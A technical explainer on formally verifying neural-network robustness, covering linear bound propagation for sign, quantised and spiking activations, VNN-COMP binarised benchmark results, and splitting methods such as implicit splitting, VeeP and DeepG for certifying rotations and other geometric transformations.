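To add an operation to auto_LiRPA by hand, a user writes a small class with three main parts. The first computes the operation, and the second computes an output interval from an input interval. The third performs one step of backward substitution. It picks the lower or upper line according to the sign of the output's coefficient, multiplies the line's slope and constant by that coefficient, and returns both products. The user also has to derive the lines for every kind of range that can occur.

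Some applications also require a pair of lines that bound the activation function's derivative. For example, a control barrier function separates a system's safe states from its unsafe ones, and proving that the system stays safe requires bounds on the barrier function's derivatives as well. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) therefore gives lines for both an activation function and its derivative. The derivative of a ReLU is a unit step, and for an unstable neuron the method uses the horizontal lines 0 and 1. These are valid, but on the range [−1, 3], replacing the lower line with z/3 from the previous section would reduce the area between the lines by a third.

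The substitution does not check that the lines enclose the function. Suppose a user wants an upper line with slope 0.42 for tanh on [0, 3]. The curve has slope m at z = artanh(√(1 − m)), which gives z = 1 and an offset of 0.342. If the user types arctan instead of artanh, the program gets z = 0.651 and an offset of 0.299. At z = 1, the line is then at 0.719, below tanh(1) = 0.762, so it is not an upper bound.

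The program runs without an error message, but ranges in later layers may now exclude values that occur, so none of the certificates that use this line can be trusted. The mistake can even look like an improvement, because a line that is too low narrows the bounds and increases the number of certified images. Evaluating the function and both lines at a few thousand points on random ranges would expose this error. To rule out a violation between the test points, the user needs a proof, on paper or from a solver such as dReal.

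Comparing a verifier's results with an attack can also reveal false proofs. Shi and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper had reported verifying 96 of 100 images for one sigmoid network, but according to their attack, at most 92 could be robust. If the counterexamples are genuine, at least four of those proofs must be wrong, but the counts don't show whether the cause was an invalid linear bound or some other fault.

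## What happens when the network itself is built from jumps?

Some trained networks have a jump in every hidden neuron, mainly to save memory, time and energy. A binarised neural network stores most of its weights as +1 or −1 and uses the sign function as its activation, so each hidden neuron outputs a single bit. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that this can make a network up to 58 times faster and 32 times smaller. A quantised network rounds its weights and activations to a fixed set of levels, often 256, so that it can run on simple integer hardware. In a spiking network, a neuron adds up its input over time and sends a pulse when the total reaches a threshold, so the hardware does little work between pulses.

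Linear bound propagation is sound for all of these functions, but at a jump the two bounding lines are at least as far apart as the jump is high. In a binarised network, every jump has height 2. A verifier therefore has to treat the two sides of many jumps as separate cases.

### Two sign neurons

Amir and colleagues define sign(z) as −1 for z < 0 and 1 for z ≥ 0. A network with one input and two sign neurons shows how badly linear bounds can do:

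y = sign(x) + sign(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

For every x except zero, one neuron outputs 1 and the other −1, so y = 0. At x = 0, both output 1, so y = 2. The true minimum is 0, so the property y > −1 holds.

On the range [−1, 1], the useful lower lines for the sign function have the form −1 + mz, with m between 0 and 2. Substituting one such line for each neuron gives

y ≥ −2 + (m₁ − m₂)x.

At x = 0 the right-hand side is −2 for any choice of slopes, so optimising the slopes cannot improve this bound. The bound also gives no information about the network, because two sign neurons can never sum to less than −2.

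Splitting on both neurons gives four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs in this case | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | −x ≥ 0 | x = 0 | 2 |
| x ≥ 0 | −x < 0 | 0 < x ≤ 1 | 0 |
| x < 0 | −x ≥ 0 | −1 ≤ x < 0 | 0 |
| x < 0 | −x < 0 | none | – |

The smallest value in the table is 0, the exact minimum.

The bounds are tighter when the neurons switch at different inputs. Amir and colleagues use the example sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2), again for x in [−1, 1]. Intervals give a lower bound of −2 and a linear program gives −8/9, while the true minimum is 0. The linear program reaches −8/9 at x = −1/3, where it lets the first neuron output −1 although its input is 0. Splitting on the first neuron alone is enough to prove that the minimum is 0. If its output is 1, the sum is at least 0. If its output is −1, then x < −1/3, so the second neuron's input is above 10/3, its output is 1, and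 the sum is 0.

### Exact encodings

Amir and colleagues added the sign function to Marabou, the SMT-based verifier from earlier sections. The solver gives each sign neuron two variables, b for its input and f for its output. It first finds values that satisfy the network's linear equations and then repairs any neuron whose output doesn't match its input. For example, if b = 1 and f = −1, it changes f to 1 and corrects the equations this breaks. If repairs don't lead to a solution, the solver splits into the cases b ≥ 0 with f = 1 and b < 0 with f = −1. Each case is linear, but every further split can double the number of cases.

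*A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) uses a different kind of solver. The mixed-integer encoding of the unit step needs only one change for the sign function: the output is 2d − 1 instead of d, where d is still 0 or 1. The constraints become

f = 2d − 1, b ≤ u·d and b ≥ l(1 − d).

If the user doesn't know the range [l, u] of b, a large constant M can replace u and −M can replace l, which is valid but makes the problem harder. When the solver lets d take fractional values, the second constraint becomes f ≥ 2b/u − 1. For b = 2 and u = 4, this gives f ≥ 0. With M = 1,000 in place of u, the bound weakens to f ≥ −0.996.

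If all values in the network are +1 or −1, the verifier doesn't need arithmetic on real numbers. Multiplying an input by its weight gives 1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ. With five inputs and no added constant, the sum of these products is at least zero exactly when three or more inputs agree with their weights. Rules like this can be written in Boolean logic, so a satisfiability (SAT) solver can search for a counterexample. Amir and colleagues note that all earlier work on binarised networks used SAT solvers, which restricted it to networks whose components are all binary. An SMT solver can also handle networks that mix sign neurons with ReLUs or real-valued layers.

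### The value at zero

When a sign neuron's input is exactly zero, a mixed-integer solver may assign either output, because it cannot express the strict inequality b < 0. In the two-neuron example, it can set x = 0 and assign −1 to both neurons. It then reports y = −2 as a counterexample to y > −1, although the real network gives 2. Further splitting doesn't help, because x = 0 belongs to both cases of each neuron. The encoding is therefore sound but incomplete.

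The same problem affects methods that compute the exact set of values reaching each layer. Antal and colleagues split this set in two at each activation function. Their sets allow only ≤ constraints, so the negative part also contains zero. They also support the unit step, for which this kind of split would allow both outputs at zero.

Amir and colleagues replace b < 0 with b ≤ −ε for a small positive ε. This removes the false counterexample at zero, but it also excludes every input for which b lies between −ε and 0. If all the counterexamples are among those inputs, the solver wrongly reports that the property holds. Amir and colleagues therefore call their method sound and complete only for a sufficiently small ε.

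When a neuron adds up values of +1 and −1, the sum is a whole number, so b < 0 means the same as b ≤ −1, and ε = 1 excludes no possible values. Binarised networks usually scale and shift this sum before the sign function, but the result still has only finitely many possible values, so a small enough ε exists. But the first layer usually receives real-valued pixels, so its sums can come arbitrarily close to zero.

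A sum of exactly zero isn't rare in the later layers. With 50 inputs of +1 or −1 and no shift, it occurs for about 11% of all input patterns. Tools therefore need to use the same value for sign(0), but conventions differ. Amir and colleagues use 1, while the sign operation in ONNX, the file format that the VNN-COMP competition uses for networks, returns 0.

Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real. Ladner and colleagues did this for every counterexample in VNN-COMP 2026, using one fixed version of the software. If the input was valid but the outputs missed the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, they still gave the tool full points, although such a result could not overturn another tool's proof. This tolerance allows for small rounding differences, but it offers little protection in a sign network, where a rounding difference of 10⁻⁹ near zero can change a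 neuron's output by 2.

### From one bit to eight

A quantised activation function is a staircase, and more levels mean smaller steps. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 activations, each between −1 and 1, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Its sum then lies between −10 and 10. The bounding lines for rounding are as far apart as the levels. If that distance is s, rounding all 100 activations adds 10s to the width of the bounds on the sum:

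| Bits per activation | Levels | Step s | Width added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.133 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 | 0.078 |

With one bit, rounding is the sign function, and the added width equals the sum's entire range. With eight bits, it is 0.4% of that range. Linear bounds can therefore work nearly as well for one layer of an eight-bit network as for a real-valued one, although the added widths accumulate over many layers. (Whether a certificate for the original network covers its quantised copy is a separate question.)

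Bit-exact verification instead checks the exact result of the integer arithmetic, including rounding and overflow. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), Henzinger and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard if the condition on the outputs is a bit-vector formula, which can refer to individual bits. Verifying a real-valued ReLU network against linear conditions is NP-complete. Solutions to a problem in NP are quick to check, in this case by running the network on the proposed counterexample. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers expect some of these to be harder than anything in NP. Many readers, including Amir and colleagues, took the result to mean that quantisation makes verification harder.

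Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that this is a misreading. Verifying an already quantised network is NP-complete, with either linear or bit-vector conditions. The problem is in NP because a counterexample consists of one fixed-size number per input, so it is no longer than the network's description, and running the network on it takes polynomial time.

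The hardness result applies when the number format is part of the problem statement, with its width written as an ordinary number. A width of 1000000 takes seven digits to write, but each value in that format has a million bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the problem statement. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification is then PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, but for floating-point numbers they prove this only when the length of the exponent is fixed. With linear conditions, which are enough to express robustness, verification remains NP-complete in every setting they consider. Rounding therefore doesn't put robustness in a harder complexity class, although NP-complete problems can take exponential time in practice.

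### Spiking neurons

A spiking neuron can jump at every time step, and each pulse affects later steps because it resets the accumulated total. Suppose a neuron's total starts at 0 and grows at each of three steps by a constant input c, which can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. When the total reaches 1, the neuron sends a pulse and the total returns to 0.

If c ≥ 0.5, the neuron sends a pulse at the second step and not at the third. If c < 0.5, its total at the second step is still below 1, and it sends a pulse at the third step instead. Either way, it sends exactly one pulse. Interval propagation bounds the total at the second step between 0.8 and 1.2, so a pulse may or may not occur. The total after that step is between 0 and 1, and at the third step it is between 0.4 and 1.6, so again a pulse may or may not occur. The bounds therefore allow zero, one or two pulses. Splitting on whether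 a pulse occurs at the second step gives the exact answer.

In *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted interval propagation and CROWN to spiking neurons and used the resulting bounds during training to make networks more robust. In the best case, this reduced the error under attack by 37.7% while lowering accuracy on unmodified inputs by 3.7%. These figures do not measure how many inputs a verifier could certify.

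### Proofs for small binarised networks

Amir and colleagues tested their SMT method on an MNIST classifier with 220 neurons in six binary blocks, which classified 90% of images correctly. They left out the sign function in the first block to improve accuracy. For each of ten L_∞ limits between 0.1 and 15, they asked whether noise within the limit could change the prediction on each of 50 images. The solver answered 458 of the 500 queries within 5,000 seconds each. However, they give the pixel range as 0 to 1. On that scale, noise with a limit of 1 or more can turn the original into any other image, so half of the queries were bound to have a counterexample.

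The choice of where to split mattered far more than the linear bounds. The solver normally splits on a sign neuron in an early layer, preferring one whose input range is balanced around zero, so that the two cases are similarly difficult. When it halved the ranges of the input pixels instead, it answered only 218 queries. Switching off either of the two steps that compute linear bounds slightly increased the number of queries answered within the time limit. One of these steps always uses the two sloping lines for the sign function. On the range [−1, 3], these lines enclose 2.5 times the area of the best pair, which may partly explain why that step helped so little.

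The second test used an XNOR-Net, a type of convolutional network that mixes binary and real-valued parts. This one had five convolution filters and classified 71% of clothing images correctly. In 300 queries with limits from 0.05 to 0.3, the solver proved robustness for 138, found counterexamples for 65 and timed out on 97. Proofs took 9 seconds on average, while counterexamples took 22 minutes. As the limit rose across this range, the number of counterexamples found fell from 15 to 7 out of 50. Larger limits can only make counterexamples more common, so the search was evidently missing many of them.

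Amir and colleagues did not compare their solver with the SAT-based methods. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) describes one of these methods, which handled medium-sized MNIST classifiers that had no convolution layers. Its developers did not release a tool.

### The traffic-sign benchmark

Postovan and Erașcu created a much harder test for VNN-COMP. It consists of three binarised networks, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each, that assign German traffic signs to 43 classes. The most accurate one classifies 96.45% of test images correctly and takes up 226 KiB, compared with 6,932 KiB for the same network with 32-bit numbers. For each network, they chose three images and five L_∞ limits (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), for a total of 45 properties, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

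No tool from the 2022 competition could handle these networks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) has the first official results, and the benchmark was still part of the competition in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and in the 2025 edition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. The table compares the first results with the latest ones, from Ladner and colleagues:

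| Tool | Counterexamples, 2023 | Counterexamples, 2026 | Proofs, either year |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 42 | 36 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 22 | 0 |
| Marabou | 19 | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | – | 0 |

Most of the properties are false, which largely explains the lack of proofs. In 2023, α,β-CROWN refuted 42 of the 45, so at most three could have been provable. In 2026, at most nine could have been. The benchmark therefore mainly tests how well verifiers find counterexamples. It also shows that these networks, though accurate, are fragile. Each limit applies to nine images, so in 2023 at least six of the nine had a counterexample at the smallest limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the limits suggest, the smallest limit allows each pixel to change by at most 1.

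NeuralSAT received 35 penalties on this benchmark in 2023, for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. A footnote in the competition report attributes all of NeuralSAT's penalties to a parsing error in a different benchmark, but the report's detailed results list all 35 under this benchmark and none under that one. In draft results, Postovan and Erașcu also saw wrong answers or missing counterexamples from other tools, and they were still looking for the causes. These errors are therefore not evidence that the tools disagreed about sign(0).

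When noise affects every pixel, linear bounds alone give little information about a binarised network. Combined with splitting, they can give exact answers in small examples, and α,β-CROWN, which uses both, has refuted more properties of the large networks than any other tool. It is unknown whether α,β-CROWN can also prove properties of networks that size, because the benchmark contains so few that could be true. Amir and colleagues proved properties with a dedicated discrete solver, but for far smaller networks.

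A semantic perturbation with one parameter can be much easier to verify. Suppose a brightness shift e changes every pixel by the same amount, without clipping, and the first hidden layer has 1,000 sign neurons. Each neuron's input is then an affine function of e, so it crosses zero at most once. The layer therefore has at most 1,000 switching points, which divide the range of e into at most 1,001 intervals. Within each interval, the first layer's outputs stay the same, and so does the prediction, however many sign neurons the later layers contain. Running the network once in each interval and once at each switching point, at most 2,001 times, gives the exact answer if the program computes the switching points exactly.

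## Why does rotation defeat bounds taken one operation at a time?

A colour change computes each pixel's new value from its old one, but a rotation moves the whole picture across the pixel grid, so a pixel that shows background at one angle may show part of a digit a few degrees later. Mohapatra and colleagues also wrote rotation as an SP-layer, with the angle θ as its only parameter. On a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, a single pass of the verifier certified a hue shift of 22° on the colour wheel but a rotation of only 0.006°.

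Rotation defeats these bounds for two reasons. First, linear bounds computed separately for each operation are very loose over a wide range of angles. Second, rotated images lie along a curve, but a single pass can only certify a convex set of images, so it must also cover all the averages of the rotated images.

### The rotation layer

To find the value of the output pixel at position (i, j), measured from the centre of the image, the layer first computes which point of the original ends up there:

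i′ = i cos θ − j sin θ, j′ = j cos θ + i sin θ.

This point usually falls between pixels, so the layer averages the original pixels that are less than one pixel width away. A pixel at distance d gets the weight max(0, 1 − d). The layer then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which gives shares that add up to 1. Only the shares depend on θ, and Mohapatra and colleagues treat each one as an activation function of θ with its own pair of lines.

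For the output pixel at (10, 0), the point (i′, j′) follows a quarter circle of radius 10 as θ goes from 0° to 90°. The share of the original pixel at (10, 1) starts at 0, rises to 0.95 near 5.7°, falls back to 0 at 11.4° and stays there. An upper line has to be at least 0.95 at the peak and at least 0 at 90°, so at 45° it is at least 0.51, although the true share is 0. The spikes are narrower further from the centre. In an image 224 pixels wide, a point near the edge moves about two pixel widths per degree, so each spike lasts about one degree.

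Adding up the shares makes the bounds even looser. Over the quarter circle, 31 original pixels have a positive share at some angle. Four of them, (10, 0), (8, 6), (6, 8) and (0, 10), each have a share of 1 when the path passes exactly over them. If the verifier stores only an interval for each share, its bounds allow all four shares to be 1 at once, which would make the output pixel at least four times as bright as white.

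Breaking the formula into smaller steps would be worse. Separate intervals for i′ and j′ replace the quarter circle with a full 10 × 10 square. Every weight is zero at some angle, so the lower bound on the sum of the weights is zero, even though the true sum never falls below 0.29. With a lower bound of zero, the division has no linear bounds.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, attribute Semantify-NN's loose bounds to bounding each operation separately. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) makes a similar criticism. But the functions are continuous, so narrower ranges of angles give tighter linear bounds. Between 3° and 4°, for example, the share of pixel (10, 1) rises from 0.52 to 0.70 in almost a straight line, and its upper and lower bounds nearly coincide.

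### Averages of rotated images

The second cause would remain even if the verifier had perfect bounds for every share. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass of linear bound propagation certifies a set S of images, it also certifies the convex hull of S, which consists of all weighted averages of those images. In one pass, the verifier uses the same lines for all the images.

The proof goes through the classifier layer by layer. In the first hidden layer, each pre-activation value is an affine function of the pixels, so its value at an averaged image is the same average of its values at the original images. It therefore lies within the range [l, u] that the verifier computed for S, and the lines chosen for that range are also valid at the averaged image.

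For a neuron in the next layer, substituting these lines gives a lower bound w·y + c, where y is the image. This bound is affine and is at least l for every image in S, so it is also at least l for their averages. The same argument applies to the upper bound, so the neuron's value at the averaged image is again inside its range. Repeating this for each layer up to the output shows that the margin is positive at the averaged image.

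This causes no difficulty for unclipped brightness changes, because the brightened images form a line segment, which contains all its averages. Rotated images don't form a line segment, so the average of two may not be a rotated image. Mohapatra and colleagues show two rotated versions of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A good classifier should label that average an 8, in which case no choice of lines can certify both 3s in one pass. Splitting on the classifier's ReLUs doesn't help, because the average still satisfies the linear description of the input set, so the verifier has to split the range of angles instead.

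Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, found a similar limit with images from a turning camera. They bounded each pixel's value as a single function of the camera angle and passed the resulting convex region to a complete verifier, which adds no further looseness. They certified 76% of 100 MNIST images for turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. Some of the failures may be real misclassifications rather than the result of images in the region that the camera could not produce, and the percentages do not distinguish the two. They name input splitting as the usual remedy.

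### How many pieces are enough?

A two-pixel example shows how each cause affects the number of pieces. Suppose the attack set is the arc (cos t, sin t), with t from 0° to 90°, and the classifier is correct for every image at least 0.95 from the origin. Every image on the arc is at distance 1, so the classifier is correct on the whole arc.

A pass over the whole arc also has to cover the average of its two ends, (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.707 from the origin. In general, the hull of a piece spanning an angle w is closest to the origin at the midpoint of its chord, at distance cos(w/2). Splitting the arc into two equal pieces raises this distance to cos 22.5° = 0.924, which is still too small. With three pieces it is cos 15° = 0.966, and the proof can succeed.

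If the verifier stores only an interval for each pixel, every piece becomes a box. With three pieces, the box around the middle one still has a corner at (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the number of equal pieces needed in each case, including for stricter classifiers:

| Distance required | Pieces if each is replaced by its hull | Pieces if each is replaced by a box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 17 |
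| 0.99 | 6 | 79 |
| 0.999 | 18 | 786 |

With w in radians, the hull falls short of the arc by about w²/8 and the box by up to about w/2. Making the pieces ten times narrower reduces the hull's error by a factor of 100, but the box's error only by a factor of 10. In this example, bounding each pixel by lines in t does as well as the hull, because the chords below cos t and sin t, taken at the same t, trace exactly the chord of the arc.

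Real networks show a similar difference. FGV, a fast verifier that runs on a GPU, uses intervals. Cohen and colleagues compared it with their own tool, Super-DeepG, which computes linear bounds for the whole transformation (the next section explains how). The test was a rotation of up to 10° in either direction on a CIFAR-10 network:

| Tool | Width of each piece | Number of pieces | Images certified | Time per image |
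|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1,000,000 | 23% | 44.4 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10,000,000 | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 s |

It is unclear why FGV stops improving at 23%, since in theory interval bounds on a continuous function keep getting tighter as the pieces shrink. Rounding may be responsible if FGV uses single-precision numbers, because the narrowest pieces span 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ radians, less than the gap between adjacent single-precision numbers just below 1.

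How the network is trained also matters. On networks trained for FGV, FGV certified about as many images as Super-DeepG, using pieces 8 to 80 times narrower. On MNIST, it took 0.002 seconds per image, compared with 0.17 for Super-DeepG.

### Explicit and implicit splitting

The simplest remedy is ordinary input splitting, which Mohapatra and colleagues call explicit splitting. The verifier divides the range of angles into parts and runs a complete pass on each, recomputing the pre-activation ranges, the bounding lines and the backward substitution. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) proves that the worst bound over the parts is valid for the whole set.

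Explicit splitting addresses both causes because narrower pieces have tighter lines and smaller hulls, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of pieces. A few pieces were enough for colour changes. Mohapatra and colleagues found that rotation needed about 40,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they considered infeasible.

They therefore introduced implicit splitting, which shares most of the work between pieces:

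1. The verifier divides the range of angles into small pieces and bounds the rotated pixels separately for each.
2. It computes the pre-activation range of every neuron in the next layer of the classifier, again separately for each piece.
3. For each neuron, it merges these ranges by taking the lowest l and the highest u.
4. It chooses one pair of lines for the merged range, and all the pieces use it.
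5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each layer up to the output, where the worst bound over all the pieces is the result.

Building the matrices for backward substitution takes most of the time, and the verifier now does this once instead of once per piece. It then only has to evaluate the resulting affine bounds over each piece's small range of angles.

With implicit splitting, the lines in the classifier are looser than with explicit splitting because they have to be valid over the merged ranges. All the pieces share these lines, so the whole procedure counts as one pass, and the convex-hull theorem applies to all the pieces together. Implicit splitting therefore tightens the bounds on the rotation itself but doesn't make the hull any smaller. In the two-pixel example, even if the arc were implicitly divided into a thousand pieces, the verifier would still have to include the point (0.5, 0.5),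 and the proof would fail.

### Results for rotation

Mohapatra and colleagues therefore combined the two. They divided the range explicitly into intervals of 0.5° and each interval implicitly into 100 pieces. The table gives the average certified angle in degrees, along with the smallest angle at which a grid search changed the prediction to the target class:

| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit pieces | Both kinds of splitting | Grid attack |
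|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| The same, trained against L_∞ noise | 1.376 | 2.866 | 45.49 | 46.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2048 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
| Traffic signs, 4 × 256 | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

For the first MNIST network, covering 46.24° takes about 93 passes, far fewer than 40,000. Training against L_∞ noise made the network easier to verify but not more robust to rotation. The angle certified without splitting more than doubled, but the attack succeeded at a smaller angle than before.

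On MNIST and the traffic signs, the certified angles are about 90% or more of the attack's, which fits Mohapatra and colleagues' description of them as close. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, they are only 39% and 35%. This may be because the attack's grid missed smaller angles that cause misclassification, or because the intervals were too wide. Each implicit piece was 0.005° wide, roughly what a single pass could handle on these networks, but the merged ranges and the hull covered the full 0.5°.

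A smaller experiment, with ten images and another MNIST network, varied both kinds of splitting. The entries are again average certified angles in degrees:

| Explicit interval | 1 implicit piece | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.27 | 50.0 | 50.12 | 50.18 | 50.24 |
| 0.5° | 0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| 1.0° | 0 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 1.5° | 0 | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
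| 2.0° | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 3.0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 30.0 |

With 0.3° intervals, five implicit pieces give nearly all of the improvement, and 15 more add only a quarter of a degree. With 1.5° intervals, the average certified angle levels off at 40° after ten pieces, while narrower intervals reach 50°. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that the convex hull may explain this, because certifying every weighted average of the rotated images is harder than certifying only the rotated images. The looser bounding lines over merged ranges would have a similar effect, and the experiment can't separate the two.

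Many of the averages are close to multiples of 10. With ten images, this could happen if the verifier certified each image either up to about 100° or hardly at all. The difference between 40° and 50° may therefore come from a single image.

### Predicting the size of the next piece

Splitting the range into equal pieces is inefficient because the bounds are tighter in some parts of the range than in others. The hardest part determines the width of every piece, so the verifier wastes time on pieces that are too narrow everywhere else. Branch and bound starts with the whole range, so it spends time on pieces that are too wide before it reaches a workable size.

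Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, present a system called VeeP that instead predicts how wide the next piece should be. It starts from the original image and extends the certified range one piece at a time, using two curves. The sensitivity is the verifier's lower bound on the margin for a piece of width δ, and the velocity is the width certified per unit of time:

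sensitivity ≈ a + b·e^(cδ), velocity ≈ v·δ·e^(−hδ).

VeeP fits the constants to its most recent attempts and adjusts the sensitivity curve by running the classifier once at the point where the next piece begins. It then chooses the width with the highest predicted velocity among those with a positive predicted sensitivity. The velocity curve peaks at δ = 1/h, so VeeP uses that width if its predicted sensitivity is positive, and otherwise uses the widest piece that should still succeed.

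In one example that changes the brightness of an ImageNet photograph, VeeP first tries widths of 0.0001 and 0.001, for which the verifier returns margins of 1.50 and 1.38. It then predicts a width of 0.0028, for which the verifier returns a margin of 0.01, just enough for a certificate. A wrong prediction wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because the verifier still has to certify every piece.

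The exponential form of the sensitivity is an empirical fit, but the general shape arises because the bound on the margin falls faster as more ReLUs become unstable. The extended version of *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) gives an example of a small network where the bound stays at 2.8 as long as every ReLU is stable. Once δ passes 1, one ReLU is unstable and the bound falls by 1 per unit of δ. From δ = 2, two ReLUs are unstable and the bound falls by 2.2 per unit. In a large network, thousands of these slope changes blend into a smooth curve.

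Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen asked each method to certify the range up to the nearest counterexample that a grid search had found. The table shows how much of that range each method certified, averaged over 50 images, and how long it took:

| Network and perturbation | VeeP | Branch and bound | Equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 100%, 0.5 min | 100%, 1.2 min | 98%, 4.1 min |
| MNIST, brightness and contrast | 99%, 26.1 min | 98%, 35.2 min | 81%, 77.3 min |
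| CIFAR-10, hue | 99%, 27.5 min | 62%, 59.1 min | 77%, 48.9 min |
| ImageNet, lightness | 93%, 64.8 min | 17%, 83.4 min | 52%, 71.4 min |

In a separate test without a time limit, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as using equal pieces. VeeP took only 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical method that always uses the best next width.

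The VeeP experiments covered brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, but not rotation. VeeP relies on neighbouring pieces behaving alike, which may be less true for rotation because original pixels keep entering and leaving the weighted averages. Its speed-up therefore may not carry over to rotation.

### Several parameters at once

Splitting is practical for rotation because there is only one angle. With several parameters, the pieces have to cover every combination of values, so if each of k parameters needs n pieces, the total is n^k. For example, Cohen and colleagues verify shifts of up to one pixel in each direction by dividing the horizontal and vertical ranges into ten each, which gives 100 pieces.

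VeeP handles at most two parameters. In the table above, adding contrast to brightness on the same MNIST network raised its average time from half a minute to 26 minutes, even though the target range was slightly smaller, at 0.56 for each parameter instead of 0.61 for brightness alone.

A camera's movement has six parameters, three angles and three directions of travel, and Durand and colleagues vary them one at a time. Varying all six together would take a million pieces at ten per parameter, and about 650 billion at 93 per parameter, as in the MNIST rotation test. Adaptive methods such as VeeP can use wider pieces where the margin is large, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Tighter bounds on each piece therefore reduce the total far more when there are several parameters. If they halve the number of pieces needed along each of six parameters,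 the total falls by a factor of 64.

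## How are tight bounds obtained for a whole geometric transformation?

A rotation layer computes sines, distances and weights before it produces a pixel value, and bounding these operations one at a time loses precision at every stage. But once the original image is fixed, each output pixel's value depends only on the transformation parameters. For a rotation, plotting the pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1, against the angle gives a curve. A verifier can bound the whole curve directly with one line below it and one above it, without bounding the intermediate operations.

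In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) obtained tight bounds for rotation, translation, scaling, shearing and any combination of them, with or without changes in brightness and contrast. Several later tools build on their system, DeepG.

### The pixel function

To find the value at position (i, j) of the transformed image, DeepG computes which point of the original ends up there, interpolates the original image at that point, and applies any change of contrast α and brightness β:

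G(κ) = α·I(T⁻¹(i, j)) + β.

Here T is the geometric transformation, κ stands for all the parameters, and I is bilinear interpolation. At a point (x, y), bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, where pixel (k, l) has weight (1 − |x − k|)(1 − |y − l|). If the point lies a quarter of a pixel width to the right of one column and halfway between two rows, the two pixels on the left each get weight 0.375 and the two on the right each get 0.125. The four weights always add up to 1, so this formula needs no division, unlike the one in Semantify-NN's rotation layer.

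The best lower line w·κ + b for a range of parameters leaves the smallest average gap below the curve:

minimise the average of G(κ) − (w·κ + b), subject to w·κ + b ≤ G(κ) for every κ in the range.

The constraint has to hold at infinitely many values of κ, so a linear programming solver cannot handle the problem as it stands.

### Fit, measure the error, shift

DeepG divides the parameter range into pieces and finds the lower line for each piece in three steps:

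1. It evaluates G at a number of random parameter values and solves the problem above as a linear program, with the average and the constraints taken over these samples only. This gives a slope w′ and an offset b′, but the line may cross the curve between samples.
2. It bounds the largest violation, which is the maximum of h(κ) = w′·κ + b′ − G(κ). The result is a number M for which M ≤ max h ≤ M + ε, where ε is a tolerance that the user chooses.
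3. It lowers the line by M + ε, so b = b′ − M − ε. The line is now below the curve everywhere on the piece.

The upper line follows in the same way with the signs reversed. LinSyn also fits a line to samples and then shifts it, but it checks the result with an SMT solver, whereas DeepG uses a limit on how fast h can change.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate the steps with one pixel of a handwritten digit that rotates by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 (0.785 radians). They take five samples:

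| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.9φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

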